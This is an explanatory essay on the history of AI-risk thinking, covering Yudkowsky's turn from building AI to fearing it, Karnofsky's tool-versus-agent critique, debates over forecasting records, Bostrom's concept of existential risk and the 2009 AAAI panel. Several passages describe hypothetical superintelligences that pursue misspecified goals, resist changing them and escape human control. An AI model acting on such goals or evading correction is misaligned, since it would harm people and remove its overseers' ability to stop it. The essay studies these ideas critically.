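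The change also undid his argument for racing to build AI. Hurrying makes sense only if a hastily built AI is less likely to destroy humanity than the nanoweapons that might arrive during a delay. In 2000 he thought nanoweapons were very dangerous and trusted AI. Once he believed that a carelessly built AI would almost certainly kill everyone, the same comparison favoured waiting, even if his view of nanotechnology had not changed.

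His settled view appears in a list of propositions that the economist Caplan (2016) quotes and answers. They hold that intelligence can serve almost any goal and that AIs are "not automatically nice". A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could kill people without hating them, because they contain atoms it could use. Making it more intelligent would not change this. If it considered whether to start caring about people, it would judge the change by its existing goal, predict that it would make fewer paperclips, and decide against it. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. The paperclip argument assumes that the machine has a definite goal and chooses everything by it, which is true of some imaginable machines but perhaps not of others.

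The date of this conversion is hard to confirm. A reader who commented on the 2008 post cited a message Yudkowsky wrote on 9 December 2002, but could not tell whether it came before or after the realisation. The reader also asked whether Yudkowsky had then reconsidered AI as the best route to the Singularity. He evidently had not given it up. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quotes an essay from 2005 or earlier in which Yudkowsky described the few brilliant people he wanted as programmers and said that his current theory of AI was considerably deeper than the published one. He still meant to build an AI, but no longer believed that he could build it first and worry about its morality later.

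The institute's own accounts further obscured its change of aim. In the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), its president, Michael Vassar, wrote that it had been a leader since 2000 in studying the impact of advanced AI, and that its mission was now to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society". Its website, in a passage that *Other Existential Risks* reproduces, promised to confront "both the opportunity and the risk". A reader of either would not guess that the founders had set out to build such an intelligence themselves within ten years and had given little thought to its goals.

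### The beliefs that survived

Yudkowsky kept most of the views he had held in 2000. He still thought that intelligence confers enormous power, so anything far more intelligent than humans would achieve its goals. Muehlhauser and Helm, who both worked for the institute, wrote that a self-improving AI might become so much more powerful than humans that nobody could stop it. If its goals differed from ours, the result could be disastrous. The transhumanists had made nearly the same claims about superintelligence's power when they expected it to cure ageing, but they had assumed its goals would be good.

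Yudkowsky also still expected the change to come suddenly, and from a small group. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he described his usual scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team adds a few deep insights to the published science and writes an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, setting off an intelligence explosion. The team's choices about the AI's goals then settle the future for everybody. When Hanson asked about economic growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky replied that this sounded right only for the end of the process, after the AI had acquired nanotechnology. Hanson thought that progress would depend much more on computing power and accumulated knowledge, which would make it harder for any one small team to get so far ahead.

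These beliefs made losing the other one frightening. People can notice and correct a bad machine if powerful machines arrive gradually and in many places, but if a single machine becomes unstoppable within weeks, its builders have to get its goals right the first time. While Yudkowsky believed that any superintelligence would be good, he welcomed a sudden arrival because it would end the danger from nanotechnology sooner. When he gave up that belief but kept the rest, he concluded nearly the opposite.

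Vassar also remained hopeful, writing in the *Strategic Plan* that machines with stable, beneficial goals could bring "unprecedented well-being to Earth and beyond". Research on creating "a positive singularity" was first on the list of priorities. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) had revised his account of what such a machine should aim at, proposing, roughly, that it should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. He predicted that a new insight would make the theory out of date by late June, then added that this had taken two days.

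Yudkowsky did not become a critic of technology in general. In *Raised in Technophilia*, written six years after he decided to stop trying to hasten AI, he still thought his childhood had taught him fairly well who was in the wrong in disputes over technology. As an example, he cited an estimate that the slowness of the US drug regulator prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs, and causes between 20,000 and 120,000 by delaying good ones. One reader objected that these figures leave out the quack remedies that nobody tries to sell because they would never be approved. But Yudkowsky treated a technology whose first failure might kill everyone differently from those whose failures kill some people and let the rest learn.

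### Karnofsky's criticism and the new name

The most thorough outside criticism of the institute came from Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities for donors. Karnofsky took the institute's subject seriously, and had written in an earlier post for GiveWell's blog that AI brought enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, advised against giving the institute money and argued that its work, if it had any effect, would make a catastrophe more likely.

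Karnofsky asked his readers to imagine that the institute had a superintelligence and a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. He quoted Wei Dai, a computer engineer with a background in cryptography, who had observed that cryptographers keep finding mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice. The proof or the definition of safety might be wrong, or the machine might have false beliefs about the world that came to light only after it had begun to change things. The institute itself held that a small error anywhere would be fatal. Karnofsky argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them, and that this one would stake more on an untested theory than any before it.

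Karnofsky's alternative was to build tools instead of agents. An agent works out which action would best achieve its aim and carries it out. A tool does the same calculation and shows the user the result. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and has no reason to trick a driver who prefers another. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculation from action in nearly all existing software. If they can also do so in an advanced AI, they can leave out the action and even use a very intelligent tool to help solve the problem of Friendliness. He complained that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent.

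He also thought the scenario too specific, because specialised programs might change the world so much before general AI appeared that earlier theories of Friendliness would be useless. He compared some of the institute's research to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He thought it over 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

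Karnofsky also criticised the organisation itself. In 2009 somebody stole $118,803 from it, about 22 per cent of that year's budget of $541,080. Its staff claimed unusual insight into rationality but had, in his opinion, no impressive achievements. He doubted whether its best-known supporters shared its fears. The investor Peter Thiel appeared to want faster innovation in general, and Ray Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky suspected that they might be supporting the institute because they valued its conferences or liked ambitious technology. If so, the institute still drew part of its support from enthusiasm for the Singularity, which it now feared.

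Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become the institute's executive director, accepted much of Karnofsky's criticism. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not clearly answered in any of the institute's writing. In a comment on the post, he described comprehensive changes already under way.

In response to the proposal about tools, Yudkowsky pointed out that plenty of software already acts without asking anyone, including factory robots and programs that trade shares in microseconds, because human approval is often too slow to be worth having. He argued that a tool powerful enough to matter would also have to decide what to tell its user, and its designers would have to specify what counted as a good explanation. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and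 the program tells him that he will certainly die of it soon. He kills himself in despair, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky argued that preventing such answers takes the same skills as designing a safe agent, and concluded that the world needed specialists in Friendly AI either way.

Yudkowsky's reply shows that a tool would not be safe just because it only talks. It does less to answer Karnofsky's first objection, which had turned the institute's reasoning against its own plan. In the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky had insisted that nobody should build a superintelligence on a best guess. The two men disagreed about whether theory could ever provide more than a best guess without experiments. Karnofsky's confidence in tools now looks misplaced in one respect. Tools could be kept separate from systems that act, and programmers trained large language models to produce text for people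 to read, which is roughly what he meant by a tool. But companies soon connected the models to other software so that they could act, because there was money in doing so.

In 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. The new name referred to research rather than to the singularity, the event its founders had wanted to bring about. Karnofsky was still talking to its staff that October, and Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that Yudkowsky planned to write up open problems in Friendly AI while his colleagues organised research workshops. This was closer to what Karnofsky had asked for than the rationality training and popular writing he had criticised. His criticism doesn't fully explain the change, since the *Strategic Plan* had already put open research problems first in 2011 and proposed handing the rationality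 training to another organisation. Karnofsky later came to take the danger from AI much more seriously.

### Do the early forecasts count against the later ones?

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, raised this question in June 2022, after Yudkowsky had begun saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

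Two of Yudkowsky's predictions were clearly wrong. In an essay last revised in 1999, he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and called its deliberate misuse a virtual certainty. In 2001 he expected his small team's AI to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute sponsored a new programming language, Flare, for building this AI, and Flare's promoters expected to use it to solve problems that no other language could realistically handle.

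The other examples are more debatable. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had given weak reasons for expecting a few insights and a little computing power to transform the world abruptly, and that progress since 2008 had depended on huge amounts of computing and data. He also criticised Yudkowsky's use of "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem that any agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising some quantity. Karnofsky had already noted in 2012 that one can fit such a quantity to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps, so one cannot predict a machine's behaviour from the theorem alone. After further discussion, Garfinkel said he might leave this example out because others had shown him a more charitable reading.

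Garfinkel admitted that he had picked the examples to make a point, that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky, and that it might be unfair to bring up what someone believed at twenty. He included the nanotechnology forecast because it closely resembled the later one about AI: both predicted near-certain doom from a technology that hardly anyone else feared. Yudkowsky had also founded an organisation on the nanotechnology forecast. Garfinkel added that Yudkowsky, in his confessions of 2008, blamed himself for fearing AI too late but did not count his expectation of nanotechnology by 2010 as a mistake.

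The safety researcher Richard Ngo objected strongly. He argued that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that those with clean records have mostly kept them by making no large claims. Many people had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, which seemed to Ngo much better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but proposed correcting for that while still giving his general outlook considerable weight. Garfinkel answered that a person can be unusually original without being unusually good at estimating probabilities, and that the first scientist to take a neglected theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

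Another researcher, Rohin Shah, explained why the exact number matters. If AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone, then work to prevent extinction by engineered diseases makes a difference in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is 50 per cent, it makes a difference in half of them. Others in the discussion guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95 per cent, in which case the work would make a difference in one future out of 20. A donor choosing between the two causes would therefore want to know how well calibrated he is, while a researcher looking for ideas might not care. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not done enough to show how to weigh a poor record against long study and original work, but he stood by the claim that Yudkowsky tends towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

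That claim seems right, and it is a reason to discount Yudkowsky's dates and percentages. It does not weaken his reply to his younger self, since the fourth step of the 1997 argument fails whether superintelligence arrives in 2010 or 2100. It matters much more for the beliefs he never gave up. The belief that a small team with modest computers could build superintelligence has fared worst, because the leading systems have come from companies with enormous computing resources. It is still unclear how suddenly machines might improve once they do most of their own research, and the estimates of 2000 and 2008 are poor guides.

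## Bostrom's concept of existential risk and its transhumanist origin

Unlike Yudkowsky, whose institute worked outside the universities, Bostrom pursued the Extropians' questions as an academic. He had studied philosophy, physics and AI before he joined their mailing list, and his doctoral thesis centred on the Doomsday Argument, which uses probability theory to estimate how long humanity will last. According to Khatchadourian, the work baffled his advisers, who mostly left him alone.

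The argument treats each person as a random draw from all the people who will ever live. Suppose someone is roughly the hundred-billionth human, and the total number who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A random draw is a thousand times more likely to produce his birth number if the total is 200 billion. If he gave the smaller total a 1% chance before considering his birth number, he should now give it about 91%. Bostrom came to think that the argument may be sound in theory but that our situation does not meet its conditions. By then he had spent years treating human extinction as a problem in probability, which few other philosophers had done.

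In early 1998 Bostrom and David Pearce, a British utilitarian thinker, founded the World Transhumanist Association. Some critics found the Extropians cultish, and Bostrom and Pearce wanted an organisation for transhumanists of all political views and a form of transhumanism that academics could respect. The association started an online journal and by 2005 had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

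The association also issued a statement of principles, the Transhumanist Declaration. In the 1998 version, the signatories wrote that it would be tragic if technophobia and needless prohibitions kept people from the benefits of technology, or if a war or disaster involving advanced technology wiped out intelligent life. In a later version, they dropped the complaint about technophobia and wrote that "not all change is progress". They accepted that people could realistically lose most or all of what they value, and they listed reducing existential risks first among their urgent priorities, ahead of preserving life and health. Bostrom had introduced the term "existential risk" in the association's journal.

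### Joy's call for relinquishment

The best-known warning of those years came from outside the movement. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy believed much of what transhumanists said about the power of future technology, and it horrified him. He pointed out that building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large plants, whereas small groups might one day misuse genetics, nanotechnology or robotics with little more than knowledge. He also warned that the products of these technologies could copy themselves. He proposed relinquishing the most dangerous lines of research.

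Several critics replied that such bans were unrealistic and would deprive the world of great benefits. They also thought a ban might increase the danger by driving the work underground or to countries with fewer scruples.

In his paper *Existential Risks*, published in March 2002, Bostrom thanked Joy for discussions and shared much of his diagnosis. He expected destructive replicators to be easier to build than a defence against them, and hard to regulate because they need no rare isotopes. But he thought it probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and a single breach of a ban on self-replicating weapons could be fatal. People could still influence how fast different technologies arrived, and perhaps their order. He therefore recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding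 up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies.

Some invented figures show how this works for nanotechnology. Suppose that engineers would normally build destructive replicators in year 20 and a reliable defence in year 30, and that each year in between carries a 5 per cent chance that somebody releases the replicators and kills everyone. The chance of surviving all ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Slowing the whole field by ten years moves the dates to 30 and 40 but doesn't change the odds. Delaying the replicators by four years and speeding up the defence by four leaves only two dangerous years, and the chance of survival rises to about 90 per cent. If governments impose a ban that only law-abiding laboratories obey, it might delay the replicators by ten years but the defence by twenty. There would then be twenty dangerous years,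 and the chance of survival would fall to about 36 per cent.

The policy only works if someone can tell protective research from dangerous research beforehand. In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come early and biological weapons as late as possible. But his own paper describes a dangerous result from a project that nobody would have singled out as weapons research. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones, and the work soon appeared in the open literature.

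Bostrom also thought that if a country insisted on developing advanced nanotechnology without safeguards, other countries should try persuasion, then threats and, as a last resort, a pre-emptive attack, perhaps compensating that country's people afterwards. He had defended a similar position on the Extropians' list in 1997, over Finney's objections. Joy wanted researchers to give up certain knowledge, whereas Bostrom was prepared to use force to make them wait until the defences were ready.

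Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology. He argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could help to design defences against nanotechnology. Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence destroys humanity, and *n* the chance that nanotechnology does so if it comes first. If a successful superintelligence removes the danger from nanotechnology, humanity's chance of survival is 1 − *s* when superintelligence comes first. When it comes second, the chance is (1 − *n*)(1 − *s*), which is smaller.

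This reasoning assumes that *s* is the same whenever the machine arrives. If waiting allowed researchers to cut *s* from 30 per cent to 10, and *n* were 10 per cent, then building superintelligence first would give a 70 per cent chance of survival and building it second 81 per cent. The case for haste therefore depends on how much people can learn about control in the meantime. By the end of 2002, Yudkowsky had decided that he had to learn about control before going any further.

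### The paper of 2002

Bostrom presented an early version of his paper on existential risk at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001, so nanotechnology enthusiasts were among the first to hear about the concept. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice on the institute's website, he invited comments and wondered whether the draft might become one of its white papers.

Bostrom began by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. A risk may be personal, local or global, and it may be endurable or terminal. Among personal risks, car theft is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. Among local risks, a recession in one country is endurable and genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, because humanity can recover from it. Bostrom called a risk existential if it is both global and terminal. An existential disaster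 would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom gave several reasons for treating existential risks as a separate class. People have learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an existential disaster that way. Every country gains when one country reduces the risk, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Hardly anyone had studied the subject, and Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks.

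A risk can be existential in Bostrom's sense even if the disaster was never physically possible. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but the test carried an existential risk as long as they were unable to rule it out. Bostrom regarded this as the sound core of the precautionary principle, but thought that stronger versions easily become too simple.

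Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

| Class | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | Misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | Exhausted resources, a world government that stops progress |
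| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives in a form that realises very little of what is possible and desirable | Takeover by one enhanced upload, flawed superintelligence |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything we value | Evolution that favours efficient beings with no use for play or art |

Superintelligence is fourth on Bostrom's list of bangs, which he ranked roughly by probability as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, then nuclear war, then somebody switching off a computer simulation that we may be living in. In his example of a badly programmed superintelligence, somebody asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Its programmers had mistakenly let a means to the goal become the goal itself.

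A machine with faulty goals might also let people survive in a world of very little value, an outcome Bostrom called a shriek. A machine that works perfectly might do the same if it belongs to a small group with peculiar ideas about how everyone should live. Bostrom thus distinguished whether a machine does what its owners want from whether what they want is worth having, two problems that later writers often conflate. He doubted the scenario familiar from films, a conventional war between people and robots of roughly human ability.

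In 1998 Bostrom had not thought it likely that a superintelligence's creators would give it the wrong values by mistake, but he now listed this among the leading ways humanity could die out. He still had no theory of how to prevent such a mistake, and referred readers to Yudkowsky for further analysis. Superintelligence also remained one of his remedies, as he suggested that a friendly one might coordinate the posthuman world well enough to prevent a "whimper".

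### Why failure to become posthuman counts as a disaster

Three of the four definitions, all but that of a bang, mention posthumanity, by which Bostrom meant a society of posthumans. In one of his crunches, "technological arrest", the transition to a posthuman world simply proves too difficult. This would count as an existential disaster even if nobody died early or suffered any injustice, and people lived in peace and comfort until the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable.

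Bostrom himself wrote that we should not blame technology for the greatest risks. By his definition, a failure to develop technological civilisation would be an existential disaster, so without technology the chance of avoiding one would be nil. The argument is valid, but it rests on the premise that an unenhanced human future is a failure, so it could not persuade anyone content with such a future.

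The definition also affects what Bostrom recommended. He proposed a rule of thumb, "Maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Suppose a permanent world government could forbid enhancement and every technology that might lead to it, giving humanity a 95 per cent chance of a billion comfortable years. Without that government, humanity would have a 60 per cent chance of a splendid posthuman civilisation and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. The ban has no chance of an okay outcome in Bostrom's sense, so under Maxipok it is better to go without it, though many people would prefer the ban. Bostrom did say that the rule was only a first approximation and that other moral aims exist, but he gave no guidance on when those aims should override it.

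Bostrom was less sure how to count people alive now. Many of them would like to become posthuman, and if their chance to do so is a large part of what makes the future desirable, then the 150,000 deaths each day are part of an ongoing disaster. On that view, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would come too late. He left the question open in this paper, but soon returned to the losses caused by delay.

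Bostrom's subjective opinion was that the probability of an existential disaster is no less than 25 per cent. He did not specify a time period. The figure includes the outcomes he called crunches, shrieks and whimpers as well as extinction, so it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction alone.

### Oxford and the revised definition

Bostrom had arrived at Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow by 2003. He learned through Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in enhancement, that the computer entrepreneur James Martin planned to fund research on the future there. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), Martin gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute, enough to support a few people for three years.

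Ough writes that in its early years the new institute was concerned mainly with the ethics of human enhancement, and that one of its chief projects, funded by the European Union, was on improving cognition. Anders Sandberg, who had argued for nanotechnological immune systems on the Extropians' list, started work there in January 2006. He and Bostrom worked out what technical advances mind uploading would require. The staff also studied catastrophes, and in 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that covered asteroids, nuclear war and nanotechnology. They largely wound down the work on enhancement in the early 2010s, when progress in machine learning drew them towards AI. The institute closed in April 2024 after a long conflict with Oxford's philosophy faculty.

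By then a revised definition had become standard. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The new word "desirable" is important because someone who regards enhancement as worthless could accept this definition and deny that a world without posthumans has lost anything.

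Bostrom again listed four kinds of disaster, which correspond closely to his earlier classes, but he now defined them by technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity may die out before reaching maturity, permanently stagnate or collapse before reaching it, reach it in an irredeemably flawed way, or reach it and then ruin itself. A world that permanently stops short of maturity therefore counts as a disaster, however happy its inhabitants. Bostrom also wrote that permanently ruling out every transformative change in human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". In 2002 this had followed from his definitions, but he now presented it as a possibility, so critics could dispute it without rejecting the whole concept.

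### The objection from hidden values

Scholars of the field broadly agree that the concept of existential risk came from transhumanism. Beard and Torres (2020), in *Ripples on the great sea of life*, divide research on existential risk into three waves and trace the first to an explicitly transhumanist worldview. Scholars disagree about how much of that worldview remains in the concept and whether it matters.

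Gleiberman (2023) makes the harshest charge, arguing in *Effective Altruism* that transhumanists adopted the language of safety to make their programme respectable while continuing to promote the same technologies. She cites some evidence, a 2002 strategy document in which James Hughes, the World Transhumanist Association's secretary, advised the movement to embrace government action on safety if it wanted public support. But when Bostrom raised the danger of extinction in August 1997, he was writing to other transhumanists, many of whom found his conclusions unwelcome. A wish to impress outsiders therefore doesn't explain why he took up the subject, though it may explain why the movement later gave it such prominence.

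A more careful objection came from inside the field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Bostrom's institute, and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that research on existential risk was not yet fit for its purpose. Cremer wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors because of disagreements over whether to publish and how funders would react. They developed the argument in a 2024 book chapter with the same title.

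Cremer and Kemp maintain that the dominant approach combines three uncommon beliefs: transhumanism; total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest possible sum of well-being and so favours creating enormous numbers of happy beings; and strong longtermism, the view that in some situations we ought to choose whatever is best for the distant future. Few people hold all three. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men. Cremer and Kemp grant that an unpopular belief may be true, but they object that a small and unrepresentative group has built its own idea of a good future into a term that politicians and the United Nations take to mean danger to everyone.

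Their best example is a civilisation that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definitions put this in the same category as extinction by nuclear war, so they say he treats the two as morally equivalent. This is a fair criticism of Maxipok, which sorts outcomes only into those that are okay and those that are not, but it goes too far as a criticism of the definitions, because one can put two outcomes in the same category without thinking them equally bad.

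The usual reply is that survival preserves choice. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the first researchers at Bostrom's institute, defined existential risk in *The Precipice* (2020) as a threat to "humanity's longterm potential", which he took to include every future open to us. He proposed that people first make themselves safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with the future. People don't have to be transhumanists to want the risk reduced, because a utilitarian, a Catholic and a conservationist might all want different things, and none of them can pursue their aims if everyone is dead.

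Cremer and Kemp answer that people cannot identify threats to their potential until they know what that potential is, but Ord postpones that question until after the threats are gone. Keeping options open doesn't solve this problem either, since nobody wants to preserve the option of a permanent tyranny, and people can exclude it only if they have already judged some futures to be bad. Cremer and Kemp also observe that Bostrom's openly transhumanist wording at least lets readers see what they are being asked to accept, whereas Ord's more neutral wording may hide it.

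Ord's reply is convincing for extinction, as Cremer and Kemp largely concede. It is also convincing for permanent collapse or dictatorship, which would take away choices that people of many outlooks want to keep. It is much less convincing for the crunches. If a free society considers enhancement and declines it, generation after generation, it has used its power to choose and can still change its mind. If the technology proves too difficult, people lose no option, because they never had one. Bostrom nevertheless counted that second case as a disaster in 2002, and only someone who already values posthuman life has much reason to agree.

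The value of keeping a posthuman future possible also has to be weighed against the risk, since it may mean developing machines or engineered organisms that could kill everyone. People with no interest in enhancement would be running that risk for other people's hopes, which gives them a reason to prefer bans. Cremer and Kemp think that researchers have dismissed bans too quickly. They doubt that anyone can predict decades ahead which technologies will prove dangerous, or that slowing some and hastening others would be easier than stopping the worst. They point out that the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and that a 1976 convention against such methods seems to have curtailed further research. The example refutes the idea that nobody can ever stop a technology, but Bostrom's claim was about technologies with large commercial potential,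 and weather modification as a weapon had very little.

People who agree that extinction would be terrible may still disagree about how terrible. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. On her view, there are strong reasons to prevent extinction, but a disaster that left only a few survivors might be almost as bad. Bostrom thinks the difference between the two could be greater than all the harm people have ever suffered, because the survivors' descendants might still fill the galaxy.

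## How the AAAI panel of 2008–09 judged the Singularity

Bostrom and his critics argued about how much humanity would lose if a superintelligence went wrong. Most AI researchers doubted that anyone would build one soon, but they had seldom explained why. In 2008 their main professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel to examine the question. AAAI's president at the time was Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft.

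Horvitz had been a friend of I. J. Good, and he told Khatchadourian that Good called many of his own ideas "P.B.I.s", for partly baked ideas. Now outsiders were studying one of them like the Bible. Horvitz thought researchers should find out whether they could do anything to prevent a poor outcome, even if they considered the scenarios crazy or improbable. He gave a more defensive reason for the panel in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), saying that the field would have to make some sort of statement sooner or later, "given the rising voice of the technorati". He added that technologists were replacing religion, and compared their ideas to the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will suddenly carry the faithful up to heaven.

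### The meeting at Asilomar

AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. Other members included Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, leaders in machine learning; Sebastian Thrun, whose driverless car had won a race across the Mojave Desert; and Margaret Boden, a British philosopher of cognitive science. Nobody came from the Singularity Institute or Bostrom's institute at Oxford. The panel's instructions trace the concern to Good, Vinge and Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. Neither the instructions nor the panel's report mentions Bostrom or Yudkowsky, although both had written about controlling a superintelligence by then.

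The members worked in three groups. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, led the group on the pace of progress and the control of intelligent machines. Milind Tambe's group considered nearer-term disruptive advances, and David Waltz's considered ethics and law. After several months of e-mails and phone calls, nineteen members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at the Asilomar conference grounds in California.

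The panel met at Asilomar, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The biologists had already halted some of their own experiments because of possible hazards, and their meeting led to guidelines that let the work continue. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that they chose the site mainly because it was a fabulous place for a reflective meeting. They also admired the biologists' sense of social responsibility and hoped to write something as crisp as the biologists had, for both scientists and the public. They saw little other resemblance, because the biologists had suddenly acquired a new power and needed to act urgently, while AI had advanced gracefully, at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing.

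In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman pointed out a practical difference between the biologists' experiments and AI research. The experiments posed an immediate risk to the researchers and the population, so physical containment and a ban on certain experiments did much to reduce it. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous killer drones, but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying techniques. Face recognition already existed, and driverless cars need autonomous control as much as drones do. Horvitz did suggest that some AI research might belong in a high-security laboratory, but in 2009 it was hard to say which.

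### What the panel concluded

Horvitz and Selman published an interim report in August 2009. AAAI's page on the panel links to that report and some slides, but not to a final report. They wrote that the panel members were "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". The members doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a "coming singularity", or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They were enthusiastic about nearly everything else, and expected AI to do great good in medicine, transport, education and science.

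The panelists did agree that research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable for minimizing unexpected outcomes. Verifying a program means proving that it always meets a specification, for example that a lift never moves with its doors open. This would catch many of the errors that might make a powerful machine dangerous. It would not catch the error that Wiener described in 1960, where the machine meets its specification but the specification is wrong. For example, verification could prove that a machine will make as many paperclips as possible, even if that is the wrong goal.

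McAllester's group also suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to problems that people could act on sooner. The other groups raised many such problems. Members worried that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to study their victims over a long period and then attack them in secret. They asked who would be liable when an autonomous system made a costly mistake, and what it would mean for machines to express feelings they did not have. Horvitz had recently demonstrated a system whose on-screen face told a mother it was sorry to hear that her child had diarrhoea. Mitchell told The New York Times that he had arrived thinking Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. He left wanting to speak out about the vast amounts of data on people's personal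 lives.

The advice to reassure the public fits badly with the rest of the report. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and Horvitz and Selman expected further technical work to help researchers understand how likely one was. If that work had not yet been done, the panel had little basis for announcing that the likelihood was low. The two chairs recommended explaining why scientists were comfortable, but they did not give the reasons themselves, unless they meant their remark about disappointing progress as one.

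How likely an intelligence explosion seems depends heavily on how it is defined. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, 53 per cent of respondents in a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers thought one at least 50 per cent likely. The survey defined it as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years because AI does most of the research. Someone could expect that acceleration and still reject Good's picture of machines that leave human intelligence far behind.

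The press gave a different impression of the panel. The New York Times described scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and were debating whether to limit research. Campbell (2009) wrote in the *New Scientist* article *Smart machines* that leading researchers were concerned enough to have spent the past year discussing the risks. Both accounts were accurate about crime and the other nearer dangers. But the members had met partly to calm the public, and some of the coverage made them seem as alarmed as the people they wanted to answer.

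### Kurzweil and the fear of catastrophe

Horvitz and Selman placed the hope of utopia and the fear of catastrophe at opposite ends of a range of radical views. Kurzweil, an inventor whose bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted that people and machines would merge, represented the hope. They wrote that the fear came from people worried about the "rise of intelligent machines", and that popular novels and films had encouraged them. They thought both views frightened the public because both involved drastic change and often a loss of control.

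Grouping Kurzweil's hopes with Yudkowsky's fears makes some sense, because both require machines far more intelligent than people. Showing that such machines are not coming would be an answer to both men, but the panel had not shown that. Its account of the fear also left out Yudkowsky and Bostrom's argument, which was about badly chosen goals rather than the rebellious robots of films.

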